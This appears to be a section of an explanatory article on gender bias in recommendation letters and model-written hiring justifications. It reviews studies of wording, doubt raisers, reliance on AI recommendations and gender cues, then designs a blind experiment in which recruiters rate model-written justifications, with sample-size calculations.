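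The communal score in this analysis combined communal adjectives with a count of words about other people, such as "husband", "kids" and "colleagues". The agentic score combined agentic adjectives with the broader index of thinking, action and achievement. After controlling for publications, honours, teaching and several other factors, letters that were one standard deviation more communal received ratings 0.28 standard deviations lower, or about 0.4 points. Agentic wording made no significant difference to the ratings.

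That second result suggests that a model would not improve women's chances by calling every one of them a natural leader. This is a problem for research on language models that treats less agentic wording as worse. The problem is smaller for LABE's percentages because communal sentences also lower them.

The professors also didn't rate women's letters significantly lower overall. Women's letters were more communal, and more communal letters had lower ratings, so the researchers estimated an indirect disadvantage for women through wording. Multiplying their two coefficients and converting the result to the rating scale gives a disadvantage of about 0.2 points out of nine.

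These results are correlations. The letters described 194 different people, and the number of publications correlated more strongly with the ratings than any measure of wording did. Letters for people with fewer publications also tended to be more communal. The analysis controlled for the number of publications but not for their quality. A referee with little to say about a candidate's research may have written about kindness instead, and the professors may then have rated the candidate lower because the research seemed weak.

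The way the wording was measured adds to the doubt. The researchers used combined scores partly because these were more strongly related to the ratings than the four separate scores were. Choosing a measure this way tends to exaggerate the result. They also asked three people who didn't know the hypotheses to judge how agentic and communal each applicant sounded. These judgements correlated with the word counts at only 0.12 to 0.19, so no count explained more than about 4% of the variation in the judgements.

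Even if the association between communal words and ratings were entirely causal, it would matter only where letters differ enough in their use of those words. One more communal adjective in a 250-word letter would lower the rating by about 0.3 points. But the share of communal words in ChatGPT-5.0's letters for Hannah and Eric differed by only 0.02 percentage points, which would raise Hannah's rating relative to Eric's by about 0.01 points.

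Most other research on letters has examined only their wording, with mixed results. According to Madera and colleagues' summary, Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007) found more words such as "outstanding" in letters for men who applied for chemistry posts, but no gender difference in length. The neurology study, *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, found no gender difference in its main comparison, but did find more gendered language in letters that full professors wrote for men. No study seems to have directly replicated the link between communal wording and hireability.

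### Changing one sentence

An experiment can separate the effect of a letter's wording from that of the applicant by changing only the wording. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and colleagues, 2018) did this for doubt raisers, phrases that make a reader question whether the applicant suits the job. The paper divides them into open criticism, hedging, faint praise and irrelevant personal information.

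In the same 624 letters, three coders who didn't know the applicants' gender found an average of 0.69 doubt raisers per letter for women and 0.55 for men. About 13% of the letters for women had two or more, compared with 7% of the letters for men.

305 professors from various disciplines each read a one-page letter for a junior post. The versions differed in one sentence and in the applicant's gender. In the control version, the referee believed the applicant would be "a solid independent researcher". The critical version stated that the applicant "does not have the skills to be the best researcher you have ever seen". The table shows the average ratings of research ability, on a scale from 1 to 7.

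| Sentence in the letter | Male applicant | Female applicant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.81 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Irrelevant (skiing and photography) | 3.78 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Faint praise ("better than average") | 3.66 | 3.34 | 3.52 |
| Hedging ("I am uncertain") | 3.15 | 3.67 | 3.43 |
| Criticism | 2.56 | 3.21 | 2.89 |

Open criticism lowered the rating by 0.89 points, a large effect for one sentence. The paper reports that hedging also lowered ratings significantly, but the published averages don't support this. The gap from the control is 0.35 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

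The paper also concludes that doubt raisers hurt men and women equally. The effect of gender was not significant, but each version of the letter had only about 30 readers per gender. Criticism lowered the male applicant's score by 1.25 points and the female applicant's by 0.55, so the experiment does not rule out a considerable difference.

These results suggest that a small gap in wording may matter little on average. Open criticism appeared in 14% of women's letters and 10% of men's. If each instance lowered a candidate's score by 0.89 points, the average woman would lose about 0.04 points relative to the average man. But the entire loss would fall on the few women whose letters contained the extra criticism, and it could decide the outcome for them.

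The professors lowered their ratings of research, the subject of the sentence, but not their ratings of teaching. They seem to have reacted more to the referee's claim than to the overall tone. Model-written justifications are almost always positive, so differences between them seldom involve open criticism. This experiment doesn't show whether "dependable" would get Sarah fewer interviews than "decisive" would.

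### Recommendations without reasons

Readers may also react differently when the text comes from a machine. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people follow a biased AI system when they choose job candidates. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, picked interviewees for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one was unqualified. All four qualified candidates had men's names. The analysis left out rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining round the participant chose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

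The first round had no AI recommendations. In the others, a green tick or a red cross showed whether an AI model supposedly recommended each candidate. Wilson and colleagues chose these recommendations themselves, partly to match the bias of real screening models. According to the instructions, reasons might also appear, but the researchers describe the recommendations as binary and report no test of written justifications.

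For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the White candidates in an estimated 49% of rounds. This rose to 90% when a simulated model recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the model's bias was more moderate, it favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. The recommendations strongly influenced even participants who called them poor.

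The recommendations were easy to follow because the researchers had chosen work histories of similar quality. Participants could use a recommendation to choose between nearly equal candidates with little apparent downside. They might have resisted a recommendation for a clearly weaker candidate, and experienced recruiters might behave differently.

The experiment shows that a model's verdict, given without a justification, can change who gets an interview, but it provides no evidence about the effect of adjectives. Many justifications also contain a verdict. If Sarah's text ends with "I recommend an interview" and Matthew's doesn't, readers may react to that sentence and ignore the rest. An experiment on wording therefore has to give both texts the same verdict or remove it from both.

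### What the wording reveals without the name

Such an experiment also has to hide the candidate's identity, or readers may react to the name. Even then, the wording may reveal the candidate's gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording revealed about gender in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme.

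The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each applicant's gender from the letters. With only the names removed, it was right 99.9% of the time, since the letters still contained "he" or "she". Its accuracy fell to 63% after the researchers changed every explicitly male word, including titles and family terms, to its female equivalent, so that all the letters appeared to describe women.

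Because 69% of the letters were for men, a program that always guessed "male" would have been right more often than the model, although Alexander and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as well above chance. The model labelled 40% of the women's letters and 26% of the men's as female, so the wording still carried information about gender, but not enough to identify most applicants' gender reliably. Two larger models did slightly worse.

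Next, the researchers masked the words that best distinguished the groups. "Delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" were associated with women, and "humble", "military" and "combat" with men. DistilBERT's accuracy fell only to 60%. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, apparently because it had begun to label nearly every applicant male. Masking may also remove facts about an applicant, such as military service, and a letter full of gaps is hard for a person to read.

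Removing names, pronouns and similar terms is probably enough for a blind experiment, provided the researchers check. A recruiter would not have DistilBERT's training on about 7,200 labelled letters. After the ratings, the researchers could ask each recruiter to guess the candidate's gender and see whether the guesses beat chance.

### A blind rating experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which employers rate model-written justifications without knowing whom they describe. Researchers could base one on the studies above.

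The researchers would start with several real résumés and pair each with many male and female names. A model would write more than one justification for each pairing, so that one unusual output couldn't determine the result. The researchers would replace names and pronouns with "the candidate", standardise any verdict, and ask recruiters whether they would interview the person. No recruiter would see two justifications based on the same résumé, since that would reveal the study's purpose.

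Before collecting any ratings, they would have to state the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. The earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference, solved for n, then gives the number of ratings needed for each gender. For yes-or-no answers, it is roughly

n = 2 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the average share of recruiters who say yes. If men's texts persuade 66% of recruiters and women's 60%, p is 0.63 and δ is 0.06, so n is about 1,000.

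Ratings of the same text tend to resemble each other, which raises the number to

n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per text and ρ is the correlation between them. With five ratings per text and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs about 1,400 ratings for each gender. Seven résumés, 20 names per gender and two outputs for each combination would provide the necessary 280 texts per gender. If each recruiter read one text for each résumé, 400 recruiters would be enough. More names would be safer if some names consistently produce better texts than others.

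The margin of error would be about 4 points either way. An observed difference of 1 point would be good evidence that the true difference is below 6, but a difference of 4 would not be. But a 6-point threshold may be too lenient. Kline and colleagues found a racial gap of only 2.1 points in replies from large employers, and few people would call that negligible. Detecting a gap of that size under the same assumptions would take more than 3,000 recruiters.

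Blind ratings isolate the wording, but real recruiters usually see the name. A second group could rate the same texts with names attached, including some texts under a name of the other gender. Let r(M, W) be the share of recruiters who would interview a candidate when the model wrote the text for a man but the recruiter sees a woman's name. The total gap then splits into two parts:

r(M, M) − r(W, W) = [r(M, M) − r(W, M)] + [r(W, M) − r(W, W)]

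The first bracket is the effect of the wording under a man's name, and the second is the effect of the name on readers of the women's texts. Suppose the men's texts persuade 66% of recruiters under men's names, and the women's texts persuade 63% under men's names and 60% under women's names. Better wording could then close only half of the six-point gap, because the other half comes from how readers respond to the name.

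A third group could see the full résumé beside the justification. If the gap disappears for them, the women's texts probably omitted facts that recruiters can find in the résumé. If it persists, the model's choice of words is influencing recruiters who already have the facts.
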